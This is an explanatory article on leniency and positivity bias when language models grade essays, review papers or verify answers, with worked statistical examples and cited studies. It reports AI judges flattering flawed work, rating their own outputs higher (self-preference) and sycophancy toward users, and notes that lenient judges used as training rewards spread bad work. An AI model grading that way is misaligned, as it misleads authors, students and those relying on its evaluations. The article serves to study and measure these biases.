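# Leniency and positivity bias when language models grade, review or critique work

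## What does it mean for a language model to grade too leniently?

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now score answers on tests of other AI models, review research papers, mark student essays and comment on drafts. An *LLM judge* is an LLM prompted or trained to score, grade or approve work. It shows *leniency* when, across many pieces of work, its ratings or pass rate are systematically higher than those of a stated expert baseline. The baseline might be teachers' marks, a panel's scores or a checked answer key.

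At Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, AI systems wrote most of the papers and did the first round of reviewing. One submission presented a method for making machine-written text read more like human writing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called it "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". A human expert who had not seen that review found no complete analysis of the paper's three datasets and suspected that the experiments were unfinished or the results cherry-picked. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that, on the 79 papers that also had a human score, Gemini's ratings differed from the expert's by an average of 2.73 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Three LLM reviewers worked from the same instructions, and their average scores over all submissions were 4.23 for Gemini, 3.0 for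 Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.30 for GPT-5, so Gemini's leniency is not common to all LLMs.

### How an LLM judge works

To have a language model grade a piece of work, someone writes a prompt containing the work and an instruction. The prompt usually also includes a scale or a *rubric*, which is a written list of scoring criteria, and sometimes a *reference answer*, which is a known correct answer. The model replies with text that includes the score as a number or word. Older automatic metrics compared a piece of writing with a reference text, but an LLM judge can score directly from plain-language instructions without one. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes this as the main advantage of LLM judges. Without a reference text, however, nothing outside the model determines what a 7 out of 10 means.

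In the simplest set-ups, the judge gives only a verdict. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave each judge a trivia question, a list of accepted answers and another model's answer, and told it to reply only "correct" or "incorrect". A *verifier* is a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, or an ordinary program that does the same job, such as a set of software tests.

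Essay marking usually needs a rubric. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had ChatGPT mark bioscience essays on seven criteria, then combined the marks using the university's own weights. Other judges compare two answers and pick the better one. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking these judges which response better meets named criteria, because asking only "which is better?" makes it easier for a confident but wrong answer to win.

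Peer review combines summary, critique and scoring. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) gave their models a machine-learning conference's reviewer guide and a submitted paper, then asked eleven questions in sequence. The model summarized the paper, rated its soundness and listed its strengths and weaknesses. Later, with that list still available, it chose an overall score from 1 to 10. Each score had a description; 8 was for a technically strong paper with excellent evaluation, and 3 was for one with problems such as technical flaws or weak evaluation.

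### Too lenient compared with whom?

We can only say that a language model grades too leniently if we have a baseline to compare its grades with. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked an LLM to rate chief executives from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", and point out that no one can clearly identify bias on such a scale because "outstanding" has no objective definition. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by counting a judge as lenient when it gives higher scores than human subject experts give the same responses. Four of its five judges scored higher than the experts, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, scored about one percentage point lower.

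Some studies use a looser measure. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) defines "judge generosity" as the average score a model gives to other models. This ranks judges against each other, but the most generous judge in a harsh group could still give lower scores than an expert would.

Expert grades are not a definitive measure of quality either. Kay and colleagues had only one academic's mark for each essay, and they stress that human markers often disagree substantially about essays. A gap between a judge's grades and the experts' shows that their standards differ, but not whose standards are wrong. Language models can also be harsher than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM essay graders gave lower scores than humans did. Leniency is therefore best treated as a property of one judge on one kind of work, relative to one baseline.

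### Three patterns behind one word

In this invented example, experts mark six essays, A to F, with a pass mark of 50. They fail A, B and C and pass D, E and F. Three LLM judges then mark the same essays.

| Essay | Experts | Judge with a constant offset | Judge with compression | Judge with unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 44 | 59 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 52 | 61 | 74 |
| C | 48 | 60 | 63 | 48 |
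| D | 56 | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| E | 64 | 76 | 67 | 64 |
| F | 72 | 84 | 69 | 72 |
| Average | 52 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The *offset* is the average amount by which a judge's scores exceed the experts' scores on the same work. All three judges have an offset of 12 marks, but they behave quite differently.

**Constant offset.** This judge adds 12 marks to everything. Rankings and head-to-head comparisons don't change, because every piece of work gains the same amount. Thakur and colleagues make the same point about a very strict teacher, who marks everyone down but still puts the class in the right order. The offset does change who passes, because B and C now reach the pass mark. If someone has measured the offset on expert-marked work, it is easy to correct by subtracting 12 or moving the pass mark to 62. This correction works only as long as the offset stays the same on new work, and it fails near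 the top of the scale, where there is no room to add 12 marks.

**Compression** means using only a narrow band of the scale, so that weak and strong work get similar scores. The experts' marks span 40 points, while this judge's span 10, in the upper middle of the scale, so every essay passes. Subtracting 12 points from each of the judge's marks makes A and B fail, as they should, but C still passes with 51, and the best essay drops to 57.

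The order of the essays looks reliable in the table only because the invented marks have no noise. Kay and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark the same essays five times each, and the overall mark typically varied with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for one version and 2 for the other. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, noise of that size would make neighbouring essays two marks apart swap places between a sixth and a quarter of the time. Neighbouring essays eight marks apart, as in the experts' marking, would almost never swap.

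"Lenient" describes only half of this pattern, because LLMs also give the strongest work lower marks than humans do. In the statistical model that Kay and colleagues fitted to their data, an essay that a human gave 50 would get about 16 marks more from an LLM, and one that a human gave 80 would get about 13 fewer, which puts both in the high sixties. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on psychology exams at three UK universities, found the same narrowing of marks in three frontier models. It also found that the marks are least accurate where decisions matter most, at the boundaries between pass and fail and between a first-class and an upper-second mark. If the marks narrow around the experts' own average, the offset is zero and comparing averages does not reveal the problem.

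**Unequal errors.** The last judge agrees exactly with the experts on four essays but misses what is wrong with A and B. Its *true positive rate*, the share of good work that it accepts, is three out of three. Its *true negative rate*, the share of bad work that it rejects, is one out of three. A and B are *false positives*, bad work that the judge accepts. The judge also ranks the second-worst essay first. If we subtract 12 from the scores, A and B still pass, and D, a decent essay, now fails. No arithmetic on the scores can fix this, because they don't reflect the flaws that the judge missed.

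Accuracy can hide leniency. If 90 pieces of work are good and 10 are bad, a judge that approves everything is 90 per cent accurate but has a true negative rate of zero. *OSReward* (2026), a test of judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer, criticises accuracy for this reason. Across all its judges combined, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one.

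At a pass mark of 50, all three judges in the table reject too few failing essays. The offset judge rejects one of the three and the compressed judge rejects none. Any of the three patterns can therefore produce a low true negative rate, and someone who sees only the pass/fail verdicts cannot tell whether moving the threshold would help.

Leniency is harder to correct in a written critique than in a score, because there is no number to adjust. Missed flaws do the most damage, because an author can't tell from a review what it left out. Stock praise that would suit almost any paper is a rough counterpart to score compression. Fichtl and colleagues found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by Meta's Llama 4 Scout, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. A model can also give generous scores while raising many criticisms. In the same study, GPT-5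 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for humans, but scored the papers 2.5 points higher than humans did.

### Sycophancy, self-preference and polish

Several other biases also push scores up, and people often run them together with leniency.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, so it depends on who is asking. A simple way to distinguish it from leniency is to submit the same essay twice, once with "I wrote this" and once with "a stranger wrote this". A mark that changes with the note indicates sycophancy, while a high mark both times for an essay an expert would fail indicates leniency. Bianchi and colleagues describe Gemini's glowing review as sycophancy, but nothing in the case shows that the praise depended on who was asking, so "leniency" is probably the safer word.

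*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs, or outputs like them, above equally good ones. Even a harsh judge can have it. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), five LLM judges scored work on merchant risk an average of 0.46 points above the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored their own output 1.14 and 1.03 points above the consensus, which looks like self-preference on top of general leniency. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a preference for similar text, with LLM reviewers scoring LLM-written papers higher than matched human-written ones. Human annotators more often preferred the human-written paper, but they checked only the 15 pairs where the LLM reviewers had favoured the LLM-written paper most, which is where one would expect disagreement.

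OPRAISE found that LLM marks rose slightly with an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, while human marks were barely related to any of these. A judge with this bias need not be lenient on average, since it can mark down plain writing as much as it marks up fluent writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) cautions that, for LLM peer reviewers, good agreement with humans does not rule the bias out.

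In practice these biases occur together. Fichtl and colleagues also used GPT-5 to grade the reviews, and on the conference papers it gave GPT-5's reviews 6.7 out of 7 and human reviews 3.5. The GPT-5 reviews may have been better, but they were also more than seven times as long, and GPT-5 was grading its own writing. Fichtl and colleagues raise the possibility of a bias towards GPT-like text, but measuring how much of the gap it explains would require an experiment that varies one factor at a time.

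### An old fault, and a new use for scores

Rilke and Sliwka describe decades of research showing that supervisors rarely give employees the lowest grades and that their ratings cluster at or just above the midpoint. Researchers call these habits leniency bias and centrality bias, and the second closely resembles compression. One long-standing explanation is that supervisors weigh accuracy against their concern for the person they are rating. Rilke and Sliwka found the same habits in GPT-5-mini when they asked it to sort chief executives of large US companies into fifths by performance, and it put 0.2 per cent of them in the bottom fifth. The same model showed no leniency when it was given noisy but objective data on how well workers had done a task. It was also more accurate than the human raters, who had been generous when a worker's bonus was at stake.

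An LLM judge's ratings can shape another model through *reinforcement learning*. In this kind of training, a model, called the *policy*, attempts a task many times, a judge or program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is called the *reward*. If a judge gives high rewards to bad work, training makes that bad work more common.

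## How is leniency measured against human experts?

Researchers measure a judge's leniency by comparing its grades with experts' grades for the same work. No single number is enough for this comparison. The table applies the usual measures to the three invented essay judges above, which each gave 12 marks too many on average.

| Measure | Constant offset | Compression | Unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
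| Mean signed difference | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Limits of agreement | 12 to 12 | −10 to 34 | −25 to 49 |
| Slope of judge's marks on experts' marks | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Correlation with experts' marks | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| True negative rate (TNR) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

### Comparing scores

The *mean signed difference* is the offset written as a formula:

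mean signed difference = sum of (judge's score − expert's score) ÷ number of pieces of work

Averaging the differences between model and expert marks without their signs gives the size of the disagreement but not its direction. Even a signed average can miss compression, in which the model's marks span a narrower range than the experts'. In *Grading the Graders*, Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues (2024) had eight instructors and two versions of ChatGPT mark 186 psychology essays. The average mark from the newer version, GPT-4o, was fairly close to the instructors' average, but both versions were more lenient than the instructors on weak essays and stricter on strong ones.

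Statisticians call it *proportional bias* when the difference between a judge's scores and an expert's changes along the scale. Wetzler and colleagues looked for it with a *Bland-Altman plot*, which medical researchers use to compare measuring instruments. Each piece of work is a dot, with the judge's score minus the expert's on the vertical axis and the average of the two scores on the horizontal axis. If the dots slope downwards, the judge is more lenient towards weak work than strong work. Lines at 1.96 standard deviations above and below the mean difference mark the *limits of agreement*, which should contain about 95 per cent of the differences. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* explains that these limits assume the bias and the scatter are the same all along the scale.

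A flat Bland-Altman plot does not rule out proportional bias. The plot slopes when the two sets of scores have different variances, but a judge can shrink the real differences between essays while adding enough random noise to restore the overall spread. Taffé, Zuppinger and colleagues (2022) simulated this case in *The Bland-Altman method should not be used*. Their faulty instrument gave 7 plus 0.75 times the true value, plus a lot of noise, so it read slightly high at the bottom of the range and 5.5 units low at the top. The Bland-Altman plot was nearly flat and implied a multiplier of 0.99. Fitting a line to the faulty readings against nearly exact ones gave 0.79, close to the true 0.75.

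The same method applied to grading fits this line:

judge's score = a + b × expert's score

A slope *b* of 1 means that the judge separates weak from strong work as widely as the expert does, and a slope below 1 suggests compression. Taffé and colleagues recommend this method when the reference has almost no error, which is rarely true of experts' marks. They also give the formula for what error in the reference does to the slope:

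estimated slope ≈ true slope ÷ (1 + variance of the expert's errors ÷ variance of true quality)

If the variance of the expert's errors is two-thirds of the variance in quality, a judge with no compression will have a slope of 0.6. Distinguishing compression from noise in the experts' ratings requires more than one rating of the same work.

*Correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Adding 50 points to every score or halving every score leaves it unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares human scores with those of twelve LLM judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their mean signed differences ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 below. Someone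 choosing a judge by correlation alone would not have seen this 219-point range.

Agreement statistics such as Cohen's kappa detect leniency somewhat better than correlation does. Kappa measures how often two raters give the same grade, corrected for chance, so it usually drops when a judge consistently grades much higher or lower than humans. But it does not show whether the judge is too generous or too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first screens judges by correlation, then calls a judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. A judge could pass both tests even if all its remaining errors were too generous.

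### Comparing verdicts

When the judge only accepts or rejects, two rates replace the offset and the slope:

TPR = good work accepted ÷ all good work

TNR = bad work rejected ÷ all bad work

The pass rate that the judge reports depends on both rates and on *g*, the true share of good work:

apparent pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

The work a judge passes is made up of good work it rightly accepts and bad work it wrongly accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 96 per cent of good work (its true positive rate, or TPR) but rejects only 25 per cent of bad work (its true negative rate, or TNR). *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found rates close to these for LLMs checking feedback on students' code. If 92.5 per cent of the work is good, the judge passes 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.75 = 94.4 per cent, which is less than two points too high. If only half is good, it passes 0.5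 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 85.5 per cent, which is 35.5 points too high.

| True share of good work | Apparent pass rate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 92.5% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 85.5% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 79.2% | 39.2% |
| 0% | 75.0% | 25.0% |

The judge is the same in every row. Someone who tests it on mostly good work will find it more than 90 per cent accurate, and may then use it to grade a weaker system and report a pass rate 35 points too high. Someone who knows the two rates can also reverse the formula to correct a reported pass rate, provided the rates stay the same on new work.

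The judge also shrinks differences between systems. In the table, a system with 92.5 per cent good work and one with 50 per cent differ by 42.5 points, but their apparent pass rates differ by only 8.9. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the factor by which a judge shrinks differences is always TPR + TNR − 1, known as *Youden's J*, which is 0.21 here. They recommend choosing judges by *balanced accuracy*, the average of TPR and TNR, because it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad work. In one of their examples, rule violations are rare, so ordinary accuracy favours a judge that catches 57 per cent of them but raises fewer false alarms, while balanced accuracy favours one that catches 76 per cent.

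Balanced accuracy makes sense for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure leniency. A judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.96 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.25 scores 0.605, and so does a very harsh judge with the two rates swapped. Measuring leniency requires both rates, and the TNR is often harder to estimate. If 7.5 per cent of 400 expert-checked pieces are bad, the TNR is estimated from 30 pieces, and a measured TNR of 25 per cent is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

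### An early estimate of leniency

Thakur and colleagues turned the two rates into a single leniency figure. They assumed that a judge applies the grading instructions correctly with probability *Pc*. The rest of the time it ignores the answer's quality and says "correct" with probability *P+*. A right answer can therefore pass in two ways, by correct grading or by a lucky guess, and a wrong answer can likewise fail in two ways:

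TPR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

TNR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × (1 − P+)

Adding the two equations gives Pc = TPR + TNR − 1, which is Youden's J again. The second equation then gives P+ = (1 − TNR) ÷ (1 − Pc). For the judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25, Pc is 0.21 and P+ is 0.95. Under this model, the judge guesses on 79 per cent of answers and marks 95 per cent of those "correct".

Thakur and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested on trivia answers had a P+ well above 0.5, and took this as a sign of leniency. But P+ describes only the verdicts that their statistical model attributes to guessing, so it means little without Pc. Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B had similar P+ values, 0.90 and 0.99, but their Pc values were 0.87 and 0.66. These figures imply that Llama 3 rejected about 88 per cent of wrong answers and Llama 2 about 66 per cent.

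It can also point the other way from the offset. If we put the two equations into the pass-rate formula, we get:

apparent pass rate = Pc × g + (1 − Pc) × P+

A judge therefore passes too much work when g is below P+ and too little when g is above it. GPT-4 Turbo had a P+ of 0.69, which counts as lenient because it is above 0.5. But human graders accepted 70 per cent of the answers on average, and GPT-4 Turbo scored seven of the nine models lower than they did. It was about twice as likely to accept a given wrong answer as to reject a given right one, but there were more than twice as many right answers, so the errors roughly cancelled out. On this test, it had a mild bias towards "correct" but was not lenient overall.

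One of the published estimates is probably a mistake. Thakur and colleagues list a P+ of 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, which by the same formula would make it strict with every model in the study. But in their score table, it scores eight of the nine models higher than the human graders did.

A more basic weakness is the assumption that the judge guesses. Two unknowns fitted to two rates will always fit perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the judge really guesses. The error analysis in the same paper suggests that it doesn't. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98 per cent of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34 per cent of answers that were too vague. The leniency of a judge like that will change with the kind of mistake in the work.

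### Rater severity

Averages are a poor guide when raters see different work, because a generous-looking examiner may just have had good candidates. Exam researchers handle this with the *many-facet Rasch model*, which estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. For any two neighbouring marks on a scale, the model says:

log(chance of the higher mark ÷ chance of the lower mark) = quality of the work − difficulty of the task − height of the mark − severity of the rater

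All four terms are in *logits*. If a rater's severity drops by one logit, the odds of the higher mark are multiplied by about 2.7, so a 50 per cent chance becomes 73 per cent.

*Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* (McManus, Thompson and Mollon, 2006) applied a multi-facet Rasch model to a clinical exam for UK physicians. Pairs of examiners watched the same encounter and marked it independently, so any systematic gap between their marks had to come from the examiners. Across 1,259 examiners and 10,145 candidates, differences in severity made up 12 per cent of the variance explained by candidates, tasks and examiners. Correcting for these differences would have changed the result for about 4 per cent of candidates.

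The method works only if the raters are linked by shared work. If examiner A has marked some of the same work as B, and B some of the same work as C, the method can compare A with C, but it cannot compare two groups with no such link. LLM judges are easy to link to each other because they can all grade everything. But if the data include no humans, the severity estimates only rank the judges against each other and don't show how lenient they are compared with experts. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) avoided this problem by fixing the scale with human ratings of social media comments before placing nine LLMs on it. All nine were less severe than the median human.

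In that study, a rater with low severity was quick to label a comment hateful, so the term "severe" can be misread. The sign of the scale can also differ between studies. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a higher "severity" value means a more lenient rater, and the LLM had the highest value, making it more lenient than the human raters.

The basic model also assumes that each rater's severity is constant, which *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* criticises as often too strict. A judge that is lenient on weak essays and harsh on strong ones can still get an ordinary severity estimate. Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar inconsistency when they let severity vary by question. The LLMs were especially ready to apply the overall label "hate speech", but generally less ready than their overall severity predicted to say that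 a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide.

### Choosing the human baseline

All of these measures treat the experts' grades as the standard, but how reliable those grades are depends on the task. Trivia answers are easy to grade, and the three human graders in Thakur and colleagues' study matched their own majority verdict 98.5 per cent of the time on average. Peer reviewers agree much less. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) compared one reviewer's score with the average of the others for papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, and found a correlation of 0.41. Because reviewers disagree this much, a language model's disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence about the model's grading.

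Averaging several experts' scores reduces the noise but doesn't help if the experts are all harsh. The human scores for Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who marked what. Eleven of the twelve judges gave lower scores than those humans, which could mean that the judges were severe or that the websites were generous. The comparison between judges is more reliable, because their order and the 219-point range stayed the same when Sunkavalli measured severity from the judges' own average.

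A second expert's scores also help in judging whether an offset is large enough to matter, because an offset no larger than the usual gap between two experts would be little reason to worry. Sunkavalli had 11 of the model judges score four sets of English essays that two trained raters had already marked. The raters' averages differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the most and least severe judges differed by 15 to 33 per cent.

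Researchers can also measure leniency without expert opinion by building work whose flaws they know in advance. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, assembled 210 short science answers from checklists of ten facts, leaving some facts out and often putting a similar-sounding sentence in their place. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, scores from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correlated at 0.92 with the true scores, but nearly all of its errors were lenient. It credited 10.4 per cent of the missing facts and overlooked only 0.1 per cent of those present, so its scores averaged 0.46 facts too high. This is probably the cleanest kind of baseline, but it suits work that a checklist can describe, and it is harder to build an argument whose quality is known in advance.

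Measuring a judge's leniency requires some baseline, because its own grades cannot reveal it. Zhu calculated a standard measure of a test's internal consistency from the judge's verdicts and again from error-free ones. The results were 0.522 and 0.523, so the measure reflected the set of answers and did not reveal the judge's errors.

### Regression to the mean

Many studies sort work by its human score and report that LLMs are most generous to the weakest work. Some of that pattern would appear even if the LLM were a perfectly fair judge.

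Suppose two human reviewers score every paper. Both average 5 with the same spread, and their scores have a correlation of 0.6. If we know the first reviewer's score, the best straight-line prediction of the second is:

expected second score = 5 + 0.6 × (first score − 5)

Suppose two reviewers, neither of them lenient, score the same papers. Papers that the first scored 3 average 3.8 from the second, and papers the first scored 8 average 6.8. A score of 3 usually reflects both a weak paper and an unusually strict reading, and the second reviewer is unlikely to read the same paper as strictly. If an equally unbiased LLM replaces the second reviewer and gives the same averages, it will look 0.8 points too lenient on the papers scored 3 and 1.2 points too harsh on those scored 8. This effect is called *regression to the mean*, and in the scores it looks the same as compression, where a grader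 avoids the ends of the scale.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) is exposed to this problem because it groups conference papers by their average human rating and then compares LLM ratings with that same average. LLMs gave at least a 3 to papers that humans had rated 2.5 or lower, and the inflation shrank for highly rated papers. Using an average reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the example above, papers that averaged 3 across four reviewers would still get about 3.3 from an unbiased fifth. The inflation may be mostly real, but this design can't show how much of it is.

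The remedy is to group papers by the score of one human review and leave that review out of the comparison. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) did this with ICLR papers in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. They chose the held-out review at random and compared the remaining human reviews with reviews that showed signs of LLM help. In the invented example, the remaining humans and an unbiased judge would both average 3.8 on papers with a held-out score of 3, so the false gap would disappear. In the real data, a gap remained on papers with a held-out score of 3 or less, where LLM-aided reviews were 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. On papers with higher held-out scores, the difference was close to zero.

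This method works fully only if the reviews are independent. ICLR reviewers can see each other's reviews and revise their scores, and Sharma and colleagues had only the final scores, although they cite evidence that at least three-quarters of reviews don't change. If reviewers move towards each other, the remaining human scores will be closer to the held-out score than an outsider's would be. This matters less for LLM-aided reviewers, because they took part in the same discussion, than for reviews generated entirely by an LLM afterwards. For those reviews, some of the false gap could return.

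In Sunkavalli's study, the Brazilian essays had one human score each, and the judges averaged 62 points above the humans on the weakest fifth and 216 below on the strongest. Sunkavalli treats those figures as upper limits. The English essays had two raters, so Sunkavalli could sort them by the first rater's score and compare the judges with the second. With this check, the judges compressed the marks on two of the four essay sets, showed no compression on the third and spread the marks out on the fourth.

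### Human evidence for sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy. Some tests give the model a description of the user, and others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see if the model backs down. None of the reviewed studies measured whether people perceived the responses as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues argue that flattery is about winning someone's approval, so a claim of sycophancy needs evidence of how people perceive the response. Without that evidence, they recommend narrower terms such as "agreeableness bias".

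This seems right for claims that users feel flattered, but too strict for claims about accuracy. Researchers can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare both marks with experts' marks. The comparison can show that a model marks less accurately in the user's favour, whether or not the user notices.

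## Do LLM judges accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones?

LLM judges usually accept wrong answers more readily than they reject right ones when they have no reference answer. Judges that have one often reject more right answers than they accept wrong ones. Both patterns have exceptions, and some of the evidence for leniency looks weaker when the errors are converted to rates.

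This section compares the share of wrong answers a judge accepts (1 − TNR) with the share of right answers it rejects (1 − TPR). Experts or answer keys had already settled which answers were right.

### Feedback on students' code

Jain and colleagues found a very large imbalance. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs that students had submitted for 69 high-school assignments, and the same fourteen then judged each comment as valid or invalid. This is hard because a judge has to work out what the student was trying to do and what the code actually does, then check both the diagnosis and the suggested fix. The judges had no reference answer, because many different comments on the same program could be right.

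Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 comments from six of the writers. They counted a comment as valid even if it only explained the code or suggested a tidier style, and as invalid if its advice was wrong or it referred to code that wasn't in the program. About 450 comments were invalid.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25 per cent of the invalid ones. That is only somewhat better than accepting 96 per cent of all comments at random, which would reject about 4 per cent of the invalid ones. A majority vote didn't help, as it rejected only 19.2 per cent of the invalid comments.

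Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest true negative rate of the fourteen judges, 53.5 per cent, and the lowest true positive rate, 83.8 per cent. This looks like a fairly good trade, although Jain and colleagues treat it as a large sacrifice. Compared with a judge that accepts 96 per cent of valid comments and rejects 25 per cent of invalid ones, Gemini's acceptance rate was 12 points lower and its rejection rate 28 points higher, which raises balanced accuracy from about 60 to 69 per cent. Ordinary accuracy falls from about 91 to 82 per cent, because so few of the comments were invalid.

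Gemini was also lenient by one measure and harsh by another. It accepted nearly half of the invalid comments and rejected only a sixth of the valid ones. But 92.5 per cent of the comments were valid, so those rates imply that it would call only 81 per cent of all comments valid. The largest error by any judge in estimating a writer's share of valid comments was also an underestimate. The experts found 92.8 per cent of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2 to 97.6 per cent.

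About 9.7 per cent of the verdicts were missing, mostly because a judge's output didn't match the required format. The models are also old, ranging from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models in that range were not consistently better judges than older ones, but that is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Stronger writers and harder problems

A judge's true negative rate also depends on which model wrote the wrong answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all fifteen. The judges did not see the answer keys, and they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Where possible, half of the answers each judge saw were right.

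Most judges accepted more than 70 per cent of right answers, whichever model wrote them, but the share of wrong answers they rejected varied much more. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17 per cent of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model is more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason correctly from it, so the solution is internally consistent and the judge accepts it.

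This is a problem for anyone who measures a judge once and then relies on the result, because the same unchanged judge could look strict on last year's answers and very lenient on this year's.

Problem difficulty affected the judging of right answers more than wrong ones. Judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so they rejected right answers when their own solutions were wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1 per cent of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites the same experiments, in which judges rejected 49.0 per cent of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 per cent in the easiest. On hard problems, a judge without an answer key can reject about half of the right answers and still accept many wrong ones.

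The fifteen models were GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, and none of them is current. But Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and again found that mistakes were harder to catch when a stronger model had written the answer.

### Adding a reference answer

The most direct evidence comes from giving the same judges the same answers with and without a reference answer. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, did this in three languages, after testing how much each judge knew about the task. Without a reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding one changed up to 85 per cent of the verdicts in some settings, and where human labels were available, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to those labels. That figure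 includes changes in either direction, so it isn't the share of wrong answers that the judges had accepted.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a similar gain in balanced accuracy on 500 test pairs, from 0.645 for a judge with no help to 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the last gain arises because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference, which makes it easy to recognise. Summaries are different because one text can have many acceptable summaries. Giving the judge a single reference led it to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically clear under only one of two scoring methods.

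References can make a judge too strict even on factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much newer model than Jain's judges, grade 998 answers to open-ended trivia questions against the dataset's lists of accepted answers. For 400 of these, human annotators ignored the lists and looked up the facts themselves. When the model had to answer "correct" or "incorrect", it passed about 3 per cent of the wrong answers and failed about 20 per cent of the right ones. Two versions that gave graded scores were also stricter than the annotators.

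Much of this strictness comes from the lists. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of the answers the dataset marks as incorrect are correct, because the lists are incomplete or out of date. A judge that follows such a list will reject right answers, so this one may have applied the list about right even though it was strict compared with the facts.

A test on legal questions points the same way. From the counts in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the LLM judge passed about 3 per cent of GPT-4o's wrong answers and failed 15 per cent of its right ones. Two of the researchers supplied the human ratings, using the official answers and legal documents. The judge tended to fail answers that were true but not specific enough. LLM judges aren't always this strict about detail, as GPT-4 Turbo passed most vague answers in Thakur and colleagues' trivia test.

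### When the reference is wrong

If judges rely on a reference this heavily, a wrong one should mislead them. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models marked answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions under three conditions: with no solution, with the official solution and with a false one. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers, and three human markers decided the correct marks by majority vote. All three agreed on 77 per cent of the answers.

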